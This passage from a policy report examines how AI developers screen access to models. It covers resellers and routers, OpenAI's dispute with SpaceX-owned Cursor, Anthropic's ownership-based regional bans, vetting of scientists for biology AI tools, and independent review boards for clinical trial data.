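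Nobody has published an estimate of customers' losses from the wait. Ordinary users probably lost little, since they could keep using GPT-5.5. Some customers also paid more than they would have otherwise, because GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle version, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company that spent $10,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and would have moved everything to Terra on the first day paid about $2,200 extra over the 13-day wait. Few companies switch that fast, so most lost less.

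The harm to defenders is harder to estimate. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Security teams outside Glasswing had never had a model that capable. But according to OpenAI's August figures, Sol's standard safeguards blocked nearly all advanced security work even after the public launch, so these teams mostly lost 13 days of better help with reviewing and repairing code. Some flaws will have stayed unpatched a little longer as a result, but nobody knows how many or whether an attacker used them.

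The Fable 5 suspension was more disruptive per day because customers lost a model they were already using. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks learned that the government could cut off an important supplier without warning or a defined process for restoring access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised that if such controls returned, companies might have to stop foreign employees and contractors from using a model even indirectly, through internal tools that automatically send it requests. That would be expensive for a bank with staff in 30 countries. The bank might choose a weaker but more dependable model instead, and a count of days would not include that loss.

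The benefit is just as hard to measure. Government testers may have found weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI then fixed, and keeping the model from the public for 13 days may have stopped an attack. The administration has published no findings showing either. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses.

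## Resellers, rivals and restricted regions: screening companies that pass access on

Many people reach AI models through an intermediary company rather than directly through the developer. A model router, for instance, gives programmers one account and one bill for models from many developers. An AI gateway does a similar job inside a large organisation, sending all its staff's requests through one system that can track usage and spending. Developers began to screen intermediaries more strictly in November 2026, when OpenAI started requiring them to get its approval and Anthropic spelled out its limits on resale and on who may own a customer company. Such rules can keep out competitors as well as careless resellers.

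### Why an intermediary is harder to screen

A developer can check a router, a company that passes model access on to its own customers, as easily as it can check a hospital. But checking the router reveals very little about the people who will use the model, most of whom may not have signed up yet. The developer therefore has to judge how the router verifies its users, what it filters and whether it would ban a customer who pays well.

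Suppose a router has 50,000 users, and one of them is writing malware. The developer sees a single customer sending a mixture of requests. Unless the router labels each request with a code for the user who sent it, as OpenAI once required of apps built on GPT-3, the developer can't tell which requests came from the same person. It can block the worst requests, ask the router to find the culprit, or cut off all 50,000 users. The router earns money from the culprit too, so it may not look very hard. Someone the developer has already banned could also come back through the router under a new name.

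An intermediary can also hide how many people are working together. Infobae (2026) reported that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to a coordinated campaign in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning for training another model. If a group that size sent its requests through a router, OpenAI might see only one account.

Contracts have long made intermediaries responsible for their users. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) held customers responsible for everything their end users did and banned them from reselling account access. But a developer can only enforce such terms after discovering a problem, and a small reseller may have little to lose. Reviewing a reseller's controls before granting access gives the developer a chance to prevent the problem.

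Some products avoid part of this difficulty by letting users enter their own API keys. Each user then has an account with the developer, which can screen, monitor and ban that person directly. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), IDC expects this to make it easier to trace misuse and enforce the rules. But users lose much of what they wanted from the intermediary, such as a single bill and automatic switching between models.

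### OpenAI's approval rule

A rule that OpenAI published on 21 October 2026 requires companies to get its review and approval before running a service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". The rule took effect on 20 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples. An approved company must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement with OpenAI. Coordination presumably means that a router shouldn't give someone OpenAI has banned access to its models.

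A company doesn't need this approval to build a model into its own features. A travel site that uses GPT-6 to summarise hotel reviews is exempt, though it must still follow the rest of the policy. A site that lets visitors pick GPT-6 from a menu and type whatever they like would probably need approval. Many products fall between the two, including programming tools that have their own features and also offer a choice of models.

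The exemption depends on how a company offers the model, which is only a rough guide to how much misuse will follow. AI Dungeon, which built GPT-3 into a game, might well be exempt today, even though some of its players misused the model. Still, the exemption makes the rule much easier to operate. OpenAI stopped reviewing every application in 2022, and there are probably far fewer routers than applications. One approved router can also serve a great many people, so each review covers more of the risk.

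The policy gives no criteria, timetable or application procedure for approval, and OpenAI does not appear to have named any company that it has approved or refused. The policy also has no provision for a router that was already operating and still waiting for an answer on 20 November. Such a company had 30 days from publication to notice the rule, apply and get a decision.

Under another part of the same policy, OpenAI sometimes lets a particular partner do something it otherwise prohibits, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. OpenAI may judge routers in much the same way, but the policy doesn't state this. Customers can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake in enforcing its policies, but it is unclear whether a router could appeal a refusal.

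Anthropic's rules on resale deal mainly with deception. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes changes that took effect on 12 November. Anthropic now bans customers from making money out of personal accounts, reselling subscriptions through proxies (servers that pass on other people's requests), or misdescribing their product or its end users when they build Claude into a service. The policy also covers authorised resellers and people who use Claude through a cloud platform. Anthropic can respond to a violation with a warning, slower service, a suspension or a permanent ban.

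The ban on misdescribing end users matters most for screening, because a developer that can't see those users has to rely on what the intermediary tells it. But the ban doesn't make the intermediary's description easier to check. A reseller that lies well will still get access, and Anthropic can remove it only after discovering the lie.

### How OpenAI refused Cursor, then changed its mind

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years when Cursor changed owners. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the start-up behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had merged in February with his AI company, xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's. By June, SpaceX and Cursor had spent several months training a model together (Fortune,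 2026). Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) reported that the purchase closed on 14 August.

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It would not provide any future models in the meantime, including Astra.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to IDC, he acknowledged that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok.

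OpenAI was judging the record of Cursor's new owner; nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing the models. OpenAI was worried about distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Cursor's users ask for code, corrections and reviews all day, so the answers would make valuable training data for Grok. Cursor had become a much greater risk to OpenAI because a competitor had bought it, even though its product and users were the same.

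OpenAI could act because its contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of control. Developers would do well to include such a clause in any agreement with an intermediary, since a company that passes every check at sign-up can have a different owner a year later. The time limit also helps explain why OpenAI moved so quickly, because it could have lost the right to cancel if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI gave notice and set the latest cutoff date the contract allowed.

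On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections governing the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, as well as improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. Grok Build would get the whole GPT-6 family, including the 6.2 versions of Astra and Sol, although in August OpenAI had been unwilling to supply any new model.

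So OpenAI replaced its refusal with conditions, even though the facts behind the refusal hadn't changed. SpaceX still owned both Grok and the coding tool, and its companies still had the same record of broken agreements. If OpenAI's worry was that SpaceX breaks contracts, another promise can't settle it. OpenAI would need protections it can check or enforce itself, such as the right to inspect how SpaceX stores the outputs, monitor for requests that look like attempts to collect training data, or cut off access at short notice. The companies haven't disclosed whether the agreement includes any such protections, and Clubic points out that outsiders can't tell what would prevent another dispute.

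Money may also explain the change. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public and would not gain from abandoning a popular programming tool. SpaceX, which had just paid $60 billion for that tool, may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in it, and might also like OpenAI to rent space in its data centres. Nobody has confirmed any of this, and the companies kept the financial terms secret. OpenAI could have received both better protections and a better commercial deal.

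Offering conditions in August would have been easier on Cursor's users, but SpaceX might have rejected the conditions if it hadn't been about to lose the models. Without knowing what OpenAI and SpaceX each offered during the autumn, we can't tell whether the threat was necessary.

Although OpenAI never carried out the threat, programmers who relied on its models in Cursor spent three months not knowing whether they would keep access. According to IDC, they could still have used their own API keys for supported models, but without Cursor's billing and routing. Some teams probably switched tools or prepared to, though no figures have been published.

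European law offered these users little help. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the European Union have been able to leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data with them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that these rules protect customers who want to leave, but not those whose provider ends the service. Nobody has ruled on whether the rules cover access to AI models.

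### Anthropic's ownership and regional restrictions

OpenAI looked at one owner's conduct. Anthropic's regional rules consider where an owner is, and they apply to every customer.

Anthropic had long refused to serve certain countries, but companies from those countries could set up a subsidiary elsewhere and sign up through it. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese groups were increasingly doing this in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the organisations operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions.

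Under the policy in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic won't serve an organisation that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or one that people or organisations there control or hold a majority stake in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing rules. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) reports that every country or region missing from Anthropic's list of supported ones counts as unsupported. The list omits China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Venezuela and Myanmar. The ban on an organisation extends to its employees, wherever they are.

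Here is how these rules would apply to some imaginary cases:

| Who wants to use Claude | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore company in which a Shanghai company holds 60% | No | The majority owner is in an unsupported region |
| A French employee of that Singapore company who works in Paris | No | The ban covers a barred company's staff everywhere |
| A Shanghai subsidiary of a French company | No | The subsidiary is incorporated in an unsupported region |
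| A Singapore company in which a Shanghai company holds 30% and has no other control | Yes | A minority stake isn't enough |
| A Chinese citizen who works in Paris for a French company | Yes | Neither she nor her employer is in an unsupported region |

The last case would have been decided differently under the US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the order barred all foreign nationals. Anthropic can check a company's place of incorporation and registered owners more easily than a user's nationality, at least when the company's records are public and accurate.

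Affiliates and long chains of ownership are harder to screen. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns 60% of a German one. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of the German firm, below the threshold, but it controls the Singapore firm, which controls the German one. Anthropic's rule covers control as well as ownership, so it would presumably bar the German firm too. However, a Chinese investor with a 49% stake and a private agreement to choose the directors could easily pass unnoticed.

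It's also unclear how the policy treats emigrants. According to 72news.ru, it covers companies owned by citizens of unsupported countries, while EconoTimes refers only to people located in those countries. A Russian dissident who owns a software company in Paris would be barred under the first description but not the second.

Anthropic's commercial terms make its regional policy part of the contract and apply it to a customer's own users as well as to the customer. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that the policy also covers access through cloud platforms and resellers. A reseller therefore has to keep out barred companies, but if it asks new users only for an email address and a payment card, it doesn't know who owns their employers. To enforce the policy properly, Anthropic would need to know whether and how well the reseller checks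 ownership.

Anthropic looks at ownership because the law in a country such as China can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. In its view, the people it turns away may be unable to resist that pressure, whatever their personal preferences. It doesn't claim that they are dishonest. The rule will therefore exclude some users who would have done nothing wrong, and better evidence about their work won't help them. Most of them can at least find out in advance that they will be refused, whereas a router that applies to OpenAI can't predict the answer.

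The rule's effect is uncertain. In International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China for international firms, called the 2025 version the first formal public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. He expected it to have only a modest immediate commercial effect, since many of the companies had already chosen Chinese models. Some individuals in China also reach Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The rule may lead large companies with lawyers to leave without stopping someone determined to copy the model.

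### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

A developer that refuses an intermediary can nearly always give a safety reason, often a sound one, but the refusal may also help the developer sell more. IDC argues that cutting off Cursor would have strengthened OpenAI's own Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI faces the same conflict when it decides whether to approve routers, which make it easy for customers to compare prices and switch to a cheaper rival. It could gain from keeping some routers out even if they screened their users perfectly. There's no evidence that OpenAI has done so, but this would be hard to notice without published criteria.

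The wording of a rule can show whether it serves safety or commercial interests. OpenAI's policy now explains its limits on distillation as a matter of safety, because copying a model's abilities doesn't copy its safeguards. Yet OpenAI prohibits using its outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. This bans a competitor that would add excellent safeguards, but doesn't clearly ban someone from training a specialised model that has no safeguards and doesn't compete with OpenAI. A rule designed purely for safety would depend on how dangerous the new model is and how well its maker protects it. OpenAI's rule probably serves both purposes, but its scope seems to be based on the commercial one.

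Consistency is another useful sign. Anthropic restricted the access of Windsurf, another programming tool, when OpenAI moved to buy it. When SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic kept supplying Claude, even though SpaceX also develops competing models. IDC suggests that Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computing power, for which it reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month, may have influenced the decision, according to Clubic. If so, Anthropic's treatment of a rival depended partly on what else the rival had to offer. But Anthropic could have negotiated protections with SpaceX that it didn't announce, which would be an innocent explanation.

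OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposite decisions about the same buyer in August. This doesn't prove bad faith on OpenAI's part, because Musk's companies had broken its terms, giving it direct experience that Anthropic may have lacked. But OpenAI and Musk had been fighting for years, most recently over a $150 billion lawsuit that Musk lost. A neutral reviewer might have agreed that SpaceX was a risk and still concluded that conditions would be enough, as OpenAI did in December.

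A developer's rule is more convincing when the developer gives up money to follow it. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the 2025 ownership ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". But Anthropic's motives were mixed. One of its stated reasons for the ban was that the barred companies could use distillation to compete with American and allied technology firms. According to Kommersant, Anthropic also linked its stricter enforcement in 2026 to its planned sale of shares, before which it wanted to remove customers who were breaking the regional policy.

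A developer can be right to refuse a company even if it also profits from the refusal. OpenAI, for example, should turn away a reseller that lets anyone use a dangerous model anonymously. But a developer can ask for the narrowest condition that deals with the risk. For an intermediary with weak identity checks, this could mean access to ordinary models only, or a requirement to pass on user codes. For one that belongs to a competitor, it could mean limits on storing outputs, with an outside auditor checking compliance. The developer would then refuse only companies that reject or break these conditions, and would have to tell them which condition they had failed.

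## Biology: screening scientists and buyers of synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order must decide whom to trust, much as AI developers do. A biologist can send the sequence of a piece of DNA (the order of its chemical letters) to a manufacturer, which builds the molecule and ships it. A few orders could supply part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin, so the manufacturer has reason to check both the sequence and the buyer.

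The US government issued a framework for synthetic DNA manufacturers in 2024, under President Biden. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes it as requiring companies to compare orders with databases of worrying sequences and to verify who the customer is. The Trump administration's policy discussions have also treated this screening as a national security priority and included proposals to extend and enforce it.

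The two checks work best together. A vaccine developer may have a good reason to order part of a flu virus, so a match in the database means only that someone should look more closely. Knowing who the customer is and what they work on helps them judge whether the order makes sense.

Manufacturing is a good stage for a check because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. It is also the last good opportunity, since a company can't recall DNA it has shipped, just as a developer can't recall leaked weights. Feldman and colleagues would also screen the users of the AI tools that design the sequences. They argue that checking only at the manufacturing stage leaves gaps, because people can build up dangerous knowledge before they order anything, share designs through other channels, or have the DNA made abroad.

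### Why filters on outputs fit biology badly

Some of these tools predict the shape of a protein, and others design new proteins. Scientists can use many of them through an API, which lets the host (the organisation running the tool) control who has access. Feldman and colleagues think the alternative, letting anyone in and blocking dangerous results, works badly in biology for three reasons.

First, users can get around filters that look for forbidden keywords. Second, a search for similar sequences finds only those that resemble something already in its database. If a tool designs a harmful protein unlike any known one, the search will miss it, and so will DNA manufacturers that rely on such searches. Third, scientists still can't reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will be toxic or help a microbe cause disease, and their records of what known sequences do are incomplete.

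Testing is easier in computer security, where a tester can run an attack program against a dummy server and see within minutes whether it works. Finding out what a new protein does usually takes laboratory work, which a filter can't do while the user waits for an answer.

A host that relies on filters therefore has to choose between blocking a lot of legitimate research and letting through designs it doesn't understand. Feldman and colleagues propose screening users instead, with know-your-customer checks adapted from banking.

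This is a good argument against relying on filters alone, but a user's identity is no better evidence of intent in biology than in security work. The better argument for checking users is that it is practical, because most serious users already have somebody who can vouch for them. Most designs have no effect until somebody tests them in a laboratory, and that usually requires an institution or a formal collaborator.

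Another option is to limit what the models learn. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Users of a model that never learned a dangerous skill need less screening, but leaving out the data could also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

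### The three tiers of Know Your Scientist

Under the first tier, a researcher applies through her own institution rather than directly to the host. The institution confirms her identity and job and checks whether the proposed use is legitimate. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and grants access on their approval.

Feldman and colleagues would automatically exclude anyone on the US government's lists of sanctioned people, foreign terrorist organisations and restricted trading partners, and anyone convicted under laws on biological weapons.

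Each host would decide which institutions to trust. It might ask whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research money that comes with oversight, has followed the rules in the past, or already works with the host. More dangerous tools would require stricter standards. A small model of protein sequences might be open to many institutions, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open only to those that have shown they can supervise its use.

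The second tier checks outputs using the same imperfect searches, but a match leads to human review instead of automatic refusal. Suppose two users generate sequences that resemble a flu virus. The first has said she is developing a flu vaccine, so a reviewer lets her continue. The second has said he is analysing mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. His results don't fit that purpose, so the host may freeze them and investigate.

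The third tier looks for patterns over time, such as repeated matches or access at unexpected times. Once enough warning signs build up, a person reviews the account and decides whether to suspend it.

The two later tiers both depend partly on the searches that miss new designs, so a careful user whose results never match anything would produce few warning signs. Feldman and colleagues accept that a genuine scientist who misuses a tool slowly would be hard to catch, and that a government could set up a front institution. The scheme would work best against people acting alone.

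Screening also cannot limit who uses models that anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues conclude that developers must not publish the biological tools they want to protect. That is a large demand, because open tools let other scientists check results and adapt the software without needing permission.

### How vouching changes an institution's incentives

The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous microbes and toxins, relies partly on institutions. The government decides which agents to regulate and checks individuals for security risks, while laboratories register, appoint a responsible official and control day-to-day access. Feldman and colleagues cite the program as evidence that institutions can share the work of screening.

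A university knows things about a researcher that an AI company can't easily learn. It has hired her, trained her and reviewed her experiments, and her supervisor may notice if she starts working on something strange. It can also handle a request from a junior scientist whose name OpenAI wouldn't recognize.

But the university's reputation with the host suffers if somebody it vouched for misuses a tool. If this happens repeatedly, or the university ignores misconduct, everyone there could lose access. Hosts would also share lists of the people and institutions they had removed, so that a banned user couldn't move to another tool.

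These penalties encourage careful vetting, but they may also make it too strict. Suppose a university has 500 biologists using a protein design tool, and an outsider asks it to sponsor her. The university would get some of the credit if she discovered something useful, but if she misused the tool, it would risk its standing with every host that its 500 biologists depend on. An administrator could reasonably decide that sponsoring her isn't worth the risk.

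The shared lists also make mistakes more serious, because a researcher wrongly removed from one tool could lose access to the others. Yet Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to each host, arguing that hosts face different threats and have different resources. Hosts that share bans need at least a common way to correct them. Otherwise, a researcher could win her appeal with one host and still be locked out by the rest.

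### Three applicants

The proposal counts corporate research divisions as institutions, so a chemist at a large drug company would apply through her employer, which probably has compliance staff and a history that a host can check. A start-up with four employees is harder to vet because the founder may both want the tool and vouch for its users, in which case the vouching adds almost nothing. A host could ask an outside biosafety committee or a partner university to confirm the start-up's work.

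A doctoral student working on enzymes would apply through her university, with her supervisor explaining why she needs the tool. She would probably have little trouble if her university is on the host's list. If it isn't, she could be refused because of where she studies, even if her project is harmless. This is most likely at universities without large research grants or a biosafety committee. The university would also have to tell the host when she graduates, or she could keep her access without supervision.

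**An independent researcher** would need an institution to sponsor her, vet her project and supervise her afterwards. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor somebody as an additional sign of risk. This seems unfair, because the institution might just be busy or not know her. They also argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic agent. That is convincing for the most dangerous tools, but much less so for the small protein models, where a host could accept a verified identity and some published work instead of sponsorship.

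The paper predicts little extra work for most scientists, who would make one request and then continue as normal. This is plausible for the chemist and the student, but the independent researcher could spend months looking for a sponsor.

### OpenAI's biology schemes

OpenAI runs something close to the first tier. On 16 April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research, for approved business customers in the United States. Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific were among the first customers. Eligible organisations elsewhere could get it from 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

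By late November, OpenAI offered three kinds of approved access for biology:

| Access | What the organisation gets | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's general models, for approved biology work | Vaccine development, public health, data analysis, supervised teaching and similar work |
| Rosalind Discovery | The older Rosalind 5.5 model, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring | Reading the literature, analysing data, planning experiments |
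| Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Frontier biology |

An organisation approved for Discovery needs another review before moving up to Research. As with OpenAI's tiers for security work, the more trusted group gets a more capable model. It also gets lighter monitoring, which makes sense only if the extra review is good at finding insiders who might misuse the model.

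OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind, lists three principles. The applicant's organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have rules for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. It must give access only to people with an approved need and protect its systems against intruders. The person submitting the form then goes through a government identity check and supplies basic business information.

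The terms for the general models are similarly strict. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to attest to their controls against insider threats and to promise to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

A large drug company probably has most of these controls already, but a start-up with four employees may struggle to set them up. It can assign one of the four to watch for insider threats, but that person would also have to monitor herself. OpenAI gives an anonymous reporting channel as an example of good practice, but in a company that small, colleagues could probably guess who had made a report.

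Academics have a separate route. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a laboratory at an American university can apply for the Rosalind Academic Plan through its principal investigator (the lead scientist). If the university has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the laboratory should ask to use that instead. The academic plan doesn't include the API, so a laboratory that wants to build the model into its own software would need another arrangement.

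A student can therefore get access through her supervisor. Approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to every department with the same email domain. This means more applications than under Know Your Scientist, where a university would vouch for all its biologists, but OpenAI should find it easier to remove one badly run laboratory without affecting the others.

The independent researcher has no obvious way to get access to GPT-Rosalind, and even the scheme for general models calls for a verifiable organisational affiliation. She can still use the ordinary models with OpenAI's free life sciences plugin, which connects them to more than 50 databases and other scientific tools.

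How much she loses depends on her work. In OpenAI's own tests at launch, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 kinds of research task. On the other five, a user of GPT-5.4 was apparently no worse off. The largest gain was in designing the materials for cloning DNA. In a separate test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, GPT-Rosalind's best attempts at predicting what RNA sequences do ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. OpenAI chose the best of ten attempts, which probably makes the model look better than it would in daily use. Later versions may have widened the gap between the two models.

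As with Daybreak, an administrator has to set up access after approval. In enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research is switched off for the first two weeks unless the administrator turns it on sooner.

### Anthropic's filters and its verification programme

Anthropic at first relied on the filter that sends risky biology questions from its public model, Fable 5, to an older model. On 27 August 2026, it said Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries. Researchers in biology and chemistry had to use its Opus models instead.

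According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate acceptable questions from risky ones, with expert advice, and then retrained the filter to make it more precise. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the filter still blocked some low-risk questions as a precaution.

IntuitionLabs reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by roughly 85%. If so, Anthropic decided that most of the questions it had been redirecting didn't need to be redirected. Most of those were probably honest questions, but Anthropic may also have chosen to accept more risk, and outsiders can't tell how much of the drop reflects that choice.

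Anthropic set up a Life Sciences Verification Program for work that the filter still blocks. Anthropic was also developing the access programme for its stronger Mythos models with the US government, and had enrolled the first participants by late August, but did not say how many. IntuitionLabs described the verification programme as invite-only when Mythos 5.1 was the newest model. By November, researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through it, so access for biology had moved from a closed list to an application process, as it had earlier for cybersecurity.

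Anthropic invites "life sciences researchers" to apply but describes the users it has approved as vetted organisations, so it is unclear whether a researcher without an institution could qualify. It keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, and the exemption for some existing customers covers only the cybersecurity programme. This could be a problem for a drug company that doesn't want anyone else to store its unpublished research.

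Anthropic's results suggest that being refused access to Mythos 5.2 matters much more in some fields than in others. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, because Fable's safeguards intervened on some tasks. A scientist whose work resembles that test would barely notice the safeguards, but a virologist could lose most of the model's benefit because the safeguards target work like hers.

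Anthropic also gives scientists cheaper access, with separate checks. In August it offered 10,000 places on a subscription for research teams, free at the standard level and $15 a month for heavier use. Only a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution can register, and can then add members of their laboratory. All researchers, including independent ones, can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project through Anthropic's AI for Science programme.

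The credits don't automatically remove the filters. Applications go through a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic treats its decisions as final. In a separate round of rare-disease grants, Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. This is a sensible way to help a small nonprofit, because reviewers can assess its project instead of asking whether it resembles a drug company.

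### Complaints about private gatekeepers

*Before the Rules Exist*, a commentary by the technology vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, objects that AI companies set their own rules for biological research tools and that nobody outside those companies can challenge a refusal. Existing federal rules cover laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, but the commentary finds no federal law on who may use an AI model to reason about those microbes. It also raises the problem that the main contractor on a government research project might get access while a smaller company working on the same project doesn't.

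OpenAI's forms now list its principles and many of the controls it expects, so the complaint about secret criteria is only partly right. As in its security scheme, OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs these principles and controls, for example when it compares a small laboratory doing valuable work with a large company that has better security. OpenAI also forbids customers from sharing access with outsiders, so a small contractor can't get access by using the main contractor's login.

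A laboratory that OpenAI turns down should follow the instructions in its decision notice and can contact support if the next step is unclear. OpenAI warns that reapplying doesn't guarantee approval. Its help page doesn't offer a review by anyone outside the company, such as a biosafety expert who could judge whether the proposed experiments are as risky as OpenAI thinks.

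## Independent review boards: the record in medical data and designs for AI

A laboratory that OpenAI refuses can't take its case to anyone outside the company. Medical researchers who want data from drug companies are often better off, because several companies let an independent review board, a panel outside their own management and sales staff, decide which scientists get it. The data are detailed records on every patient in a drug trial, which other scientists can use to check the company's conclusions or answer new questions. Two of the best-documented schemes had received 665 requests between them by late 2019, so there is a reasonable record of how such boards behave.

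### Two schemes for clinical trial data

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011 and has shared trial data from the American healthcare company Johnson & Johnson since 2014. The British drug company GSK set up the website ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) in 2013, and 13 other companies had joined it by 2015.

Most of the figures below come from a November 2019 workshop. The National Academies' *Data-Sharing Platforms* (2020) records what the people running the schemes reported there, and *Policies In Practice* (2019) is a set of slides by Sonali Kochhar, a member of CSDR's panel.

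| | YODA, to November 2019 | CSDR, to August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Clinical researchers who belong to the project | Five outside members, including a lay person |
| Who pays | Johnson & Johnson, through a grant to Yale | The organisations whose trials are on the site |
| What reviewers assess | The scientific purpose, and whether the data can answer the question | The scientific case, methods, publication plan, conflicts of interest and the team's qualifications |
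| Requests | 134 | 531 |
| Approvals | 117 (87%) | 338 (64% of all requests, 83% of those that reached the panel) |
| Rejections by reviewers | None | 57 |
| Time for the review | About two weeks | One month on average |
| Time to get the data | Often three months or more for the legal agreement alone | 6.4 months on average |
| Papers | 26 published | 80 published or forthcoming |

*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes how several clinical researchers judge each request for data without seeing the applicant's name or source of funding. Johnson & Johnson separately checks, also without names, whether it has the data and can anonymize it, but YODA makes the final decision. A steering committee of outside experts advised on the policy.

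CSDR considers the applicant as well as the proposal. According to its *Review of Requests*, the panel's secretariat (its administrative office) first checks that the research team includes a statistician, that the form is complete and that the team plans to publish. The sponsors, the companies and research funders behind the trials, then check whether they can supply the data. The panel members read the proposal only after these checks.

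Under CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), each panel member recommends approval, rejection with advice on resubmitting, or outright rejection. If members still disagree after discussion, the chair decides. Sponsors can't overturn the result. In exceptional cases, a sponsor may veto a request before the panel sees it because of a conflict of interest or a risk of helping a competitor. The sponsor must publish its reasons. No sponsor had used the veto by the time of the 2019 workshop, according to the National Academies.

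The panel's default is to grant access. *Clinical trial data sharing* (Kochhar, Knoppers and colleagues, 2019) reports that by January 2019 the panel had approved 291 proposals and rejected 55, of which 34 were revised and resubmitted. The usual faults were vague statistics, missing information and a summary too technical for a lay reader. YODA asked for revisions to 36 of its first 100 requests and rejected none of them.

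Between 2012 and 2016, the US National Cancer Institute approved similarly high shares of requests for data from two large cancer screening trials, 93% for one and 89% for the other, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*. High approval rates in this field therefore probably depend more on the applicants, most of whom are academics with a research question, than on who sits on the panel.

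An AI developer couldn't expect to approve the same share. The worst likely outcomes of a bad decision at YODA are a breach of privacy or a misleading paper, and the data are anonymized before outsiders see them. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have much more reason to seek access to a model that writes working attack programs than to YODA's data.

### Where the time went

The panel accounted for about one month of CSDR's average of 6.4. The legal agreement between the sponsor and the researcher's university took 3.6 months, mostly because universities wanted to negotiate their own wording. The initial checks took another 1.6 months. (The stages add up to slightly more than 6.4 because Kochhar averaged each over a different number of proposals.)

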